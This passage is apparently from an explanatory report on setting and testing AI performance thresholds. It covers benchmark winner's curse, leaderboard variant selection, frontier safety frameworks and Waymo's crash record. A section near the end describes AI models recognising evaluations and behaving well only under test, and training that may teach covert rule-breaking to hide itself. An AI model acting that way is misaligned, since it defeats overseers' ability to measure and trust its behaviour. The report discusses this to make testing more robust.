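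The hospital could use summaries that a panel had judged barely acceptable in the same way as Tool R's. The scores could still fail to reflect serious errors, because if these occur in 1 of every 1,000 summaries, a judge who reads 500 will often see none. Comparative judgement also only carries an existing standard forward, so if the first panel was too lenient, later tools will be judged too leniently as well.

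### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) found no adopted standard, official guideline or court decision defining that level. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to choose, measure and document metrics, but to leave the acceptable level to developers.

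Software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, shows why a single threshold would not work for every system. If 2 moles in 1,000 are melanomas, a program that always answers "benign" is right 99.8% of the time but useless, because it misses every melanoma. It would still pass any accuracy threshold below 99.8%.

A developer can instead count a missed melanoma as worse than a false alarm, but then it has to decide how much worse. That weight sets the standard as much as the limit on total penalty points does. Suppose each false alarm counts as 1 point, the limit is 60 points per 1,000 moles, and a detector misses 1 melanoma and raises 20 false alarms per 1,000 moles. If a missed melanoma counts as 20 points, the detector gets 40 and passes. If it counts as 50, the detector gets 70 and fails.

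The right level also depends on whether the software replaces existing care or adds to it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a detector that takes over dermatologists' yearly checks of high-risk patients should outperform the dermatologists. One that only adds a check to ordinary visits to a family doctor might be acceptable at a lower level, because the doctor still looks for suspicious moles and refers patients who have them to a specialist.

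A law that covers software for medicine, policing and education can't sensibly set one threshold for all of them. The drawback of not setting one is that the developer usually chooses the threshold and also assesses whether its own system meets it. The developer has to document and justify its metrics, so a regulator can challenge them. But a regulator who thinks the threshold is too low has no official figure to cite.

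### Negotiating what is good enough

People in organisations often set a threshold by discussion and change it as they go. Hansen and colleagues followed a BBC team that builds software to recommend programmes and articles. The team used various metrics and its own qualitative judgements to set provisional thresholds. Systems then went into A/B tests, which show different versions to different groups of users, to establish whether any was good enough to deploy.

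The team readjusted the thresholds to cope with competing goals within the BBC and with the limits of its data and technology. Hansen and colleagues conclude that deciding what is "good enough" is a political process, in which people adjust criteria that look objective.

There can be a good reason to change a threshold. If the hospital learns that only 1 serious error in 50 harms a patient, it can justify raising its limit to 2.5 per 1,000. If it raises the limit to 4 because the board has already announced Tool A, the limit can no longer rule that tool out. An outsider can tell the two apart by asking whether the hospital would have made the same change if Tool A had made 0.8 errors per 1,000, or 12. A change based on the new estimate of harm would be the same in either case, while one based on the announcement would depend on what limit Tool A needed.

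A bad recommendation wastes a few minutes of a BBC viewer's time, so the team could safely learn what was good enough by trial and error. Negotiation is more dangerous when the people who bear the risk don't take part. A hospital that negotiates its limit should at least include patients, and record the old limit, the new one and the reason for the change.

### What developers' thresholds rest on

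Developers of the most capable models publish frameworks that contain their thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. One criterion was whether the company had used risk modelling to show that its thresholds and safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance.

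None of the twelve companies had shown this. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it gave some reasons connecting its security levels to particular threats. OpenAI and Meta scored 25%, and six companies scored 10% or less.

None of the companies had stated a tolerance that combined a severity with a probability, and without one they could hardly have done better. xAI named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither company said what probability of such an event it would accept. A company that accepts a 1 in 100 chance of thousands of deaths and one that accepts 1 in a billion could both adopt OpenAI's definition. Stelling and colleagues also found that no company had documented how it set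 its tolerance.

Many of the capability thresholds are vague as well. Jackson and colleagues object to words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which companies use without defining. Some companies have been more precise. Magic, a developer of coding models, set one of its thresholds at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain cyber-attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed the figure, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.

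Stelling and colleagues scored only the commitments in the frameworks, so a company with careful but unpublished risk models would score badly. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write one of the twelve frameworks, and Anthropic has replaced the version of its framework that they scored. They took their standard from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods.

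Even a company that matched its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. That would excuse a company for lacking a precise risk model, but not for failing to state the probability of harm it is willing to accept, because choosing that probability requires no new method.

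### The comparisons inside the limits

Many limits that look absolute are based on a comparison. For example, Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that a failure preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. European guidance on the same standard traces the number to past records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, with about a tenth caused by the aircraft's systems. Regulators decided that new aircraft should do no worse, which allowed one system-caused accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided this allowance equally among them.

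| Limit | What it was compared with | Does it change when a new candidate appears? |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's 1 in 1,000 a year for workers | The most dangerous ordinary jobs | No |
| One in a billion per flight-hour | The accident record of earlier aircraft | No |
| Angoff cut score | Candidates the judges have known | No |
| Pass mark carried forward | Last year's scripts | No |
| "Material uplift" over available tools, in Amazon's framework | Whatever tools are publicly available | It can |

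In the first four cases, someone used a comparison to set a number and then kept it, which supporters of a fixed limit can accept.

The last kind of threshold is still a comparison, because it depends on which other tools are for sale. Suppose the hospital accepts any tool that makes at most half the average number of errors of the tools on the market. The average of 4, 9 and 15 is 9.3, so the limit is 4.7 and Tool A passes with 4 errors. If Tool C's vendor withdraws it, the average falls to 6.5 and the limit to 3.25, so Tool A fails even though it still makes 4 errors.

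Stelling and colleagues object similarly to clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. Jackson and colleagues think that measuring new models against earlier AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. They would rather compare new models with what people can do without AI.

A fixed threshold can still be poorly justified. HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public was close to the average yearly risk of dying on British roads in the 1980s. But people used the roads because they had to get to work, and as Fischhoff and colleagues warned, choosing an option doesn't mean approving of its risk. The comparison shows that people already put up with a similar risk, but not that they were right to do so. It is also out of date, because the risk on British roads has since fallen to about 1 in 40,000 while the limit has stayed the same.

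Supporters of the comparative view can also ask why the hospital's board chose 10 patients instead of 5 or none. The answer is probably that preventing more harm would take too much time or money that could help other patients. If so, the board chose its threshold by comparing options. Koessler and colleagues likewise expect anyone who sets a risk threshold to weigh benefits and costs.

This is a fair account of where limits come from, but the limit is still useful. The board can weigh harm against cost before it knows which tools are on offer or which one its managers want, and then hold every vendor to the result. If cheaper safeguards later make it possible to harm only 2 patients a year, the board should lower the limit, because its reason for tolerating 10 no longer holds. A supporter of fixed limits can accept that revision, because the reason for it doesn't depend on which tool the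 hospital is about to buy.

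## How to test whether the top-ranked system meets the threshold

Once the hospital network has set a limit, it can check the winner's test result against that limit. But the result tends to overstate the system's true level, because the best score usually reflects some luck as well as merit. Statisticians call this selection bias the winner's curse.

### Ten equal systems and one pass mark

Imagine ten systems that each answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run. Each takes a test of 200 questions with a pass mark of 85%, so it needs 170 right answers. None of them deserves to pass. The chance that a particular one passes by luck is the sum, for every *x* from 170 to 200, of the chance of getting exactly *x* questions right:

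*P*(pass) = Σ C(200, *x*) × 0.8ˣ × 0.2²⁰⁰⁻ˣ ≈ 4.3%

Here C(200, *x*) is the number of ways to pick *x* questions out of 200. If the ten systems make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − (1 − 0.043)¹⁰ ≈ 36%

The top score will average about 84%, which is 4 points above that system's true score. With the same questions and pass mark, the risk of accepting such a system rises from 4% when a buyer tests only one to 36% when the buyer tests ten and considers only the top scorer.

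Systems that take the same test rarely make independent mistakes, because a hard question defeats most of them. Their scores then rise and fall together, depending on which questions the test happens to include. If all ten got exactly the same questions wrong, they would have only one chance to be lucky between them. A normal approximation gives the cases in between:

| Correlation between the systems' scores | Chance that the best of ten passes |
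|---|---|
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 1 | 4% |

Shared questions therefore reduce the winner's curse, but when they do happen to be easy, several bad systems pass together.

It can be hard to know which row applies. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) studied several variants of one language model on two benchmarks. The correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but 0.46 when they weighted the two benchmarks equally. The smaller benchmark had fewer than a tenth of the questions but produced about nine-tenths of the random variation in the equally weighted score.

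### How large the bias is on real benchmarks

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the bias on 14 benchmarks. The paper's software draws a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, smaller than the full set, and ranks the models on it. It then calculates how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. After thousands of repetitions, it averages these differences and scales the average down, because luck affects scores more in smaller samples.

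On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two systems shared first place with 79.2%, and the correction lowered this to 78.3%. The 0.9-point drop is small, but 7 of the 13 new records on the benchmark in 2025 beat the previous record by less. The largest correction was on a set of 50 instruction-following tasks, where the leader's score fell from 86.8% to 82.9%. A buyer with a threshold of 85% would have accepted that model on its raw score and rejected it on the corrected one.

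To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The winner's average error was 2.4 percentage points before the correction and 0.7 after. The correction accounts only for luck in which tasks a benchmark contains, so it can't detect whether a model saw the answers in training or whether its developer reported only good results.

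### When the number of candidates is secret

Developers can also hide how many candidates they tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants of their models on Arena and could choose which score to publish. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies and also submits models to Arena.

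Researchers tried the practice by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they describe it inconsistently. In one place, 10 variants add about 100 points to the best score, and in another, 20 variants add about 50. Arena replied that these numbers came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. It also said that a policy it had published in March 2024 allowed any developer to test variants.

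The experiment with the identical copies, where each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, offers a rough check. If a developer entered 27 identical copies with that margin, the top score would be about 20 points too high on average. Arena's lower figure is therefore plausible for variants with more votes. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require variants that differ in quality, and part of that gain would be real because the developer would have found a better model.

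Arena correctly objected that the gap between the two copies was within the expected statistical noise, but a developer that publishes the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

Arena has since changed its policy (last updated 30 April 2026). Developers may still test several variants, withdraw them and keep the results private, although Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result. But according to *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena now marks an anonymously tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. This helps most if Arena discards the earlier votes. If it keeps 3,000 votes that put a model 11 points too high and adds 2,000 new ones, the score is still about 7 points too high.

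Fresh votes also help only if people vote on the model that customers will get. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). A developer that gives Arena's users early access to a model must now confirm in writing that it will release that same model.

### What "state of the art" leaves out

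Researchers often call a system "state of the art" when it has the highest average score. Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that readers take the term to mean more than that, and proposes three checks. The system should lead by more than a small fraction of the variation between tasks, win on more than 60% of tasks, and still lead when a fifth of the tasks are removed.

A system that beats its rival by 10 points on one task and loses by 1 point on each of four others leads by 1.2 points on average, but it loses on most tasks, and removing the first task reverses the ranking. Oh compared the top models on ten public leaderboards and found that more than half of the comparisons failed at least one check. On a benchmark of 57 subjects, comparisons failed most often among the top ten models, where developers most often claim to be ahead.

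These checks test only the winner's lead over the other systems. To test the winner against a threshold, a buyer can adapt the last check by removing the few tasks on which the winner did best and seeing whether it still passes.

### Retest the winner, or raise the pass mark

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner with one set of questions and use another set to test whether it meets the threshold. In the example of the ten equal systems, a bad system would have to be lucky twice, which has a probability of 0.36 × 0.043, or about 1.5%. A system that is right 90% of the time would pass the second test about 99% of the time.

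The buyer should count only the second score, because averaging the two would bring back half of the luck in the first. The buyer also has to decide in advance what to do if the winner fails. If the buyer then retests the runner-up and continues down the list until a system passes, ten systems again get a chance to pass by luck.

Developers face the same problem when they tune a system, for example by trying hundreds of versions of a prompt on the same questions and reporting the best score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers stop tuning, freeze a shortlist of versions and set aside questions not used in tuning. They then repeatedly split these questions in two, use one part to weight the versions and the other to score them, and average the results.

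A buyer should ask how strongly the weights favour the best version. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, a version that scored 85% got only about 5% more weight than one that scored 80%, so the result is close to the average for the shortlist. A hospital that will install one version should pick it first and then test it on the remaining questions.

If there are no fresh questions, the buyer can raise the pass mark to allow for the number of candidates. A single system has to get 179 of 200 questions right (89.5%) to show with 95% confidence that its true accuracy is above 85%. With ten candidates, the buyer can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% risk of error by ten and raises the pass mark to 183 (91.5%). But a system with a true accuracy of 90% would reach 179 about 65% of the time, and 183 only about 28% of the time. The correction therefore makes the buyer less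 likely to accept a system that passed by luck, but more likely to reject a good one unless the test is also made longer.

The correction works however similar the candidates are, but it is stricter than necessary when they are alike. Under Yang and Chen's illustrative assumptions, 27 related variants need the same correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

An outsider can't correct for the variants a developer tried without knowing how many there were. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before its lead stops being convincing. A lead might be convincing if the developer tried up to 17 variants, but not if it tried 27. They examined 394 leads on one leaderboard, each between a model and the next one down, and 391 were too small to be convincing even with no hidden variants. A buyer who retests the winner on fresh questions doesn't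 need to know how many variants the developer tried, because past attempts can't make a system luckier on questions that nobody has used.

### Making the threshold one of the contestants

Statisticians have a method that chooses the best system and checks it against a threshold at the same time. *On the Comparison of Several Experimental Categories with a Control* (Paulson, 1952) stud
ies how to pick the best of several options when one is a standard. *Comparisons with a Standard in Simulation Experiments* (Nelson and Goldsman, 2001) develops procedures that pick the best alternative only if it beats the standard. The standard can be a fixed number, such as the hospital's limit, or an existing system whose level the researchers must measure.

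Kim (2003), in *Comparison with a Standard via Fully Sequential Procedures*, describes a version that drops weak candidates along the way, an idea Paulson (1962), in *A Sequential Procedure for Comparing Several Experimental Categories with a Standard*, had also used. For a buyer with ten tools and a required accuracy of 85%, it works as follows:

1. The buyer chooses an acceptable risk of error, say 5%, and the smallest difference worth detecting, say 4 points. This difference is called the indifference zone, and unlike a non-inferiority margin it doesn't allow a tool to fall below the standard.
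2. Each tool answers ten batches of 50 fresh questions, and the buyer calculates how much its score varies between batches. In this example the standard deviation is 5 points for every tool.
3. The standard joins the contest as an imaginary tool that always scores 87%, which is 85% plus half the indifference zone. The extra 2 points make it harder for a lucky tool to win.
4. The buyer adds up each contestant's lead or deficit against every other, batch by batch, and drops any contestant that is too far behind another. The permitted deficit shrinks with every batch.
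5. The remaining contestants answer another batch, and the buyer repeats the fourth step until only one is left. If that is the standard, the buyer rejects all the tools.

Between a tool and the standard, the permitted total deficit after *r* batches is *a* − *r* points in this example, and never less than zero. Kim's formula for *a* is:

*a* = *η* × (*n* − 1) × *S*² / (*δ*/2) = 0.884 × 9 × 25 / 2 ≈ 99.5

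Here *n* is the number of batches in the first round, *S* is the standard deviation and *δ* is the indifference zone. The constant *η* depends on the risk of error, the number of tools and *n*.

The method needs more questions when a tool's accuracy is closer to the standard. A tool that scores 80% in every batch falls 7 points further behind the standard each time. After 13 batches it is 91 points behind, more than the permitted 86.5, so the method eliminates it. A tool that always scores 90% gains 3 points per batch and eliminates the standard after 25 batches, or 1,250 questions. A tool that always scores 87% stays level with the standard, so the buyer needs 100 batches to decide.

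Kim's procedure gives two guarantees. If no tool beats the 85% standard, the procedure chooses the standard at least 95% of the time. If one tool beats both the standard and every other tool by at least 4 points, the procedure chooses that tool at least 95% of the time. The procedure may choose or reject a tool that beats the standard by less than 4 points.

The older procedure fixes the total number of tests after the first round, so it can require more tests than necessary. In one of Kim's simulations with five alternatives and a known standard, it needed 1,918 observations on average, while the sequential procedure needed 419. Both assume that scores roughly follow a normal distribution, which is reasonable for batches of questions but not for failures so rare that most batches contain none.

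Kim also advises testing each system separately when the standard is a fixed number. Using the same questions for two systems makes the comparison between them more precise, because an easy set raises both scores, but it doesn't make comparing either system with a fixed number more precise.

### How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

The hospital's limit of 1 serious error per 1,000 summaries needs a different calculation. If a tool's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 per 1,000, the network needs enough summaries that a tool with exactly that rate would get through without an error at most 5% of the time:

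*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

Under the "rule of three", zero failures in *n* trials shows that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For failures as rare as deaths on the road, this test requires hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

If the reviewers find one error, the network needs about 4,740 summaries to draw the same conclusion. If they find two, it needs about 6,300. A test that allows no errors in 3,000 summaries is hard to pass even for a tool that meets the limit. A tool with a true rate of 0.7 errors per 1,000 summaries would pass only about 12% of the time. The network can rely on such a short test only if it expects the tool's error rate to be far below the limit.

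The winner's curse applies here too. If ten tools each make exactly 1 error per 1,000 summaries, the chance that at least one makes no errors in 3,000 summaries is about 40%. A buyer who tests ten tools and keeps the one with a clean record needs about 5,300 summaries from each to reduce that chance to 5%.

The calculation also assumes that the summaries are independent and that reviewers find every error. Ten versions of each of 300 cases provide less evidence than 3,000 unrelated cases, because a tool that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. If reviewers miss half the errors, finding none in 3,000 summaries shows only that the error rate is below 2 per 1,000.

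### When a good average hides a bad group

A tool can meet the limit overall and still be dangerous for some patients. Suppose it makes 8 serious errors in 10,000 summaries, or 0.8 per 1,000. If 6 of those errors affect the 500 patients whose notes are partly in another language, the rate for those patients is 12 per 1,000, compared with about 0.2 for everyone else.

A random sample of 3,000 summaries would include only about 150 from these patients. Even if the reviewers found no errors in those 150, the network could conclude from the rule of three only that the group's error rate is below 20 per 1,000. To show that the rate is below 1 per 1,000, the network would need to check about 3,000 summaries from that group alone.

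The network should therefore choose in advance the groups in which errors are most likely or most harmful, and collect enough cases from each. If a tool has to pass in every group, the network doesn't need to raise the pass mark to allow for the number of groups, because a tool that is bad for one group can pass only if it does well in that group by chance, however many others it is tested on. Requiring a pass in every group does mean more checking, and a greater chance that a good tool fails in one of them by bad luck.

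### Systems that recognise a test

So far, the assumption has been that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. That isn't always true. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could detect an official emissions test and turn on the full pollution controls only then. The cars met the legal limit in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road. More laboratory tests would not have exposed the problem, which researchers found by measuring the exhaust while the cars were being driven.

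Suppose 20 of 100 AI systems have a dangerous flaw, and 10 of those 20 behave well whenever they are tested. A test that catches every visible failure finds the other 10, and the buyer removes them. Of the 90 systems left, 10 (11%) are still flawed. Repeating the test won't find them, and neither will ranking the 90 by their results, because the flawed systems look as good as the rest. If systems that can recognise a test also tend to score higher, the top-ranked system is more likely to be flawed than the average remaining system.

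Retraining the systems that fail a test can be worse than discarding them. If 20 of 100 systems are flawed and the test catches 10 of them, discarding those 10 leaves 10 flawed systems among the remaining 90. If retraining instead fixes 6 of the 10 and teaches the other 4 to behave well only under test, 14 of the 100 systems are flawed and all 14 pass.

Language models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Both models and people did better when the transcript showed an AI agent carrying out a task than when it showed a conversation.

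There is evidence that recognising a test changes how an AI system behaves. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's reasoning also referred more often to the possibility of a test, and further experiments showed that such reasoning made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

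Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model's output expressed suspicion that it was being tested. This figure excludes any suspicion that the output didn't express. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with suspecting a test, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. More capable models have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 and are probably at least as good at detecting tests.

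For an absolute evaluation, this means that the failure rate in a test may be much lower than the rate in use. A comparison is safe only if the systems recognise the test equally often and respond in the same way. In this example, both models behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test:

| Model | Failure rate in use | Share of test cases it recognises | Failure rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
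| P | 4% | 90% | 0.4% |
| Q | 2% | 50% | 1% |

P ranks first and would meet a 0.5% limit on failures, but in use it fails twice as often as Q and eight times as often as the limit allows.

A buyer can make a test harder for the system to detect by using real cases. The hospital could run its chosen tool on the records of patients who are leaving that day, while staff keep writing the summaries that family doctors receive. The tool would get the same input as in normal use, so there would be little to show that it was being tested. Developers can't do the same for the most dangerous behaviour, because it would be unsafe to give a model a realistic chance to do serious harm. They have to rely more on examining the model's internal activity, limiting what it can do and monitoring it after release.

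## What comparisons with human performance have shown in driving and medicine

The hospital network could try to avoid arguing about limits by asking only whether a tool does at least as well as people. Tool A does, making 4 serious errors per 1,000 summaries compared with the staff's 6. Driving and medicine have the most evidence on such comparisons. In both fields, the result depends heavily on which people researchers use for the comparison and what they measure.

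### Which human driver to compare with

The average crash rate in a city includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose drivers average 4 injury crashes per million miles, while sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers average 2. A self-driving car that averages 3 would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one. Replacing a random selection of drivers with such cars would reduce crashes, but passengers who switched from a careful driver to one of these cars would be at greater risk.

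Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which received royal assent on 20 May 2024 according to CMS, requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer with the vehicles than without them. The second aim compares deploying the vehicles with not deploying them. The first uses a standard that people have already accepted, since "careful and competent" is the legal benchmark for judging human driving. Beating the average driver would show only an improvement, because nobody has ever decided that average driving is good enough.

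The UK government published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. One is that developers should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Another is that any comparison with human drivers should use comparable places and British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the rules.

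The draft sets no numerical target. The government argues that early deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle has met one, that crash rates vary between types of road, and that crash records arrive too late for a decision made before launch. It would instead examine how a vehicle behaves in simulations, on test tracks and on real roads. It expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to have few crashes. The Act also requires the government to check the vehicles' safety every year.

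Some respondents to an earlier consultation wanted a higher standard than the careful and competent driver, because a machine can see in all directions and never gets tired. The government replied that nobody had defined one in a measurable way. But nobody has measured the crash rate of careful and competent drivers either, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

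### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate a low death rate. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule for zero failures, the cars would have to drive this far without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was lower:

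*n* = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to be driven to compare their death rate with that of human drivers in the United States, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars' rate was no higher would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting cars on sale.

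Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to the 275 million required by the test for zero failures. But it hasn't passed that test. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. If each crash counts as one death, the cars would need to drive about 578 million miles in total, with no further deaths, to support the same conclusion as 275 million miles with none.

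Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that two deaths in 127 million miles is a worse rate than the American average of one in about 80 million. This comparison mixes deaths with drivers' involvement in fatal crashes. When two cars collide and one person dies, national statistics count one death, but both drivers have been in a fatal crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) allows a closer comparison. This study of four urban areas, by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on ordinary streets. At that rate, human drivers would be in 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles.

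Waymo's two are too few to show whether its cars are more or less deadly than human drivers. Raifman and Waymo both accept that the company hasn't driven far enough to tell. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison would need about 2 billion miles.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

Injuries are common enough to compare. Waymo publishes the difference between its crash rate and that of human drivers, both as a percentage and as a number of crashes. The approximate counts below are calculated from those two figures. The intervals come from a simple calculation that treats the human rates as exact.

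| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, but part of them could come from a poor match between the cars and the human drivers. Waymo took the human rates from police records for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates. It left out motorways and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It couldn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

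Waymo also adjusted the human injury-crash rate upward, because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. That percentage is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. Without the adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 74%.

For a long time, only Waymo's own researchers had made such detailed comparisons. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, published in The Argument, quotes an interviewee who agreed that outsiders would be more credible but said "no one else has picked up the baton". Teoh and colleagues at IIHS have since used a different method. They read the companies' reports of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo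 miles, 68% fewer than for human drivers (interval 60% to 75%).

The results for San Francisco show how much a baseline can matter. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo's figure includes the allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets its cars use, while theirs covers a wider urban area and only crashes that the police recorded. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in the city, and Teoh and colleagues' rates imply 76% fewer. Both studies find far fewer crashes for Waymo despite the fivefold difference in the human rate because they also count Waymo's crashes differently. Combining the human rate from one study with Waymo's rate from the other could give a very different answer.

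Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate for all crashes in San Francisco, including those without injuries, was only 35% lower than the human rate. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was slightly higher than the human rate. Their analysis was independent, but it relied on mileage supplied by Waymo and crash descriptions written by the companies.

Waymo's reduction in injuries is probably due in part to empty cars. Zipper reports that about half of Waymo's miles in California have no passenger, so there are fewer people in its cars who could be hurt. But airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injuries.

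The average driver is also a low standard. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, but it reports that its own rate of injury crashes is 18% of the average. Attentive drivers would have to be more than five times as safe as drivers in general to do better. In a study of insurance claims, Swiss Re and Waymo used a somewhat stricter baseline, drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's rate of injury claims was 90% lower than this group's and 92% lower than the rate for all drivers.

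Waymo may compare less favorably with other baselines. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, quotes an Impact NYC report that compared Waymo with New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. It found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a significantly higher rate of crashes causing serious injury or death. Miller rejects the finding. Waymo had only about three such serious crashes in its whole record to June 2026, so any comparison of them is sensitive to which crashes people count and where the human drivers work. Still, professional drivers are a sensible baseline for a service that would replace them.

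The evidence also applies only to Waymo. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the field has no common standard for judging safety claims.

Even Waymo says it decides whether its cars are safe enough before releasing new software, using a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. It uses the crash comparison afterwards to check that decision and doesn't treat the results as proof. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than human drivers' does not by itself make a car "safe".

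### Whether waiting for better cars costs lives

More than 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled releasing self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers, or waiting years for much safer ones. Early release generally prevented more harm in the model.

Suppose self-driving cars could do a tenth of the country's driving and were 10% less deadly than human drivers. They would save 400 lives a year. A regulator who rejected them for failing to meet a stricter limit, and waited ten years for something better, would be accepting 4,000 deaths that the cars could have prevented.

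The example assumes that early release doesn't delay the better cars. If those cars would be 90% less deadly, they would save 3,600 lives a year. A scandal that kept them off the road for 14 months would cause more deaths than ten years of early release had prevented. Such a scandal is a real possibility. Teoh and colleagues note that Uber's and Cruise's programmes each ended because of a single crash. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's car dragged an injured pedestrian in 2023. But companies may need experience on real roads to build better cars, in which case waiting would delay them too.

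Critics also object that averages leave out new kinds of failure. Zipper lists self-driving cars that drove into flood water and through an active crime scene. When the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked major junctions. The Cruise car drove about 20 feet with the pedestrian trapped underneath, whereas a human driver would probably have stopped.

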